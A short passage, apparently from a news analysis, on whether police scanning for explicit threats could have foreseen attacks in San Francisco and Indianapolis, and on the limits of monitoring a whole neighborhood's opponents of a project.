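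Police looking only for explicit threats might have found one in San Francisco, where Moreno-Gama reportedly suggested "Luigi'ing" technology executives in a podcast interview months before the attack. They would not have needed to read posts about electricity bills to find it. In Indianapolis, the same approach might have found nothing, since police had no suspect in the days after the shooting and there was no known warning. Watching every opponent of the project would have meant watching a large part of the neighborhood, and the shooter may never have posted anything.
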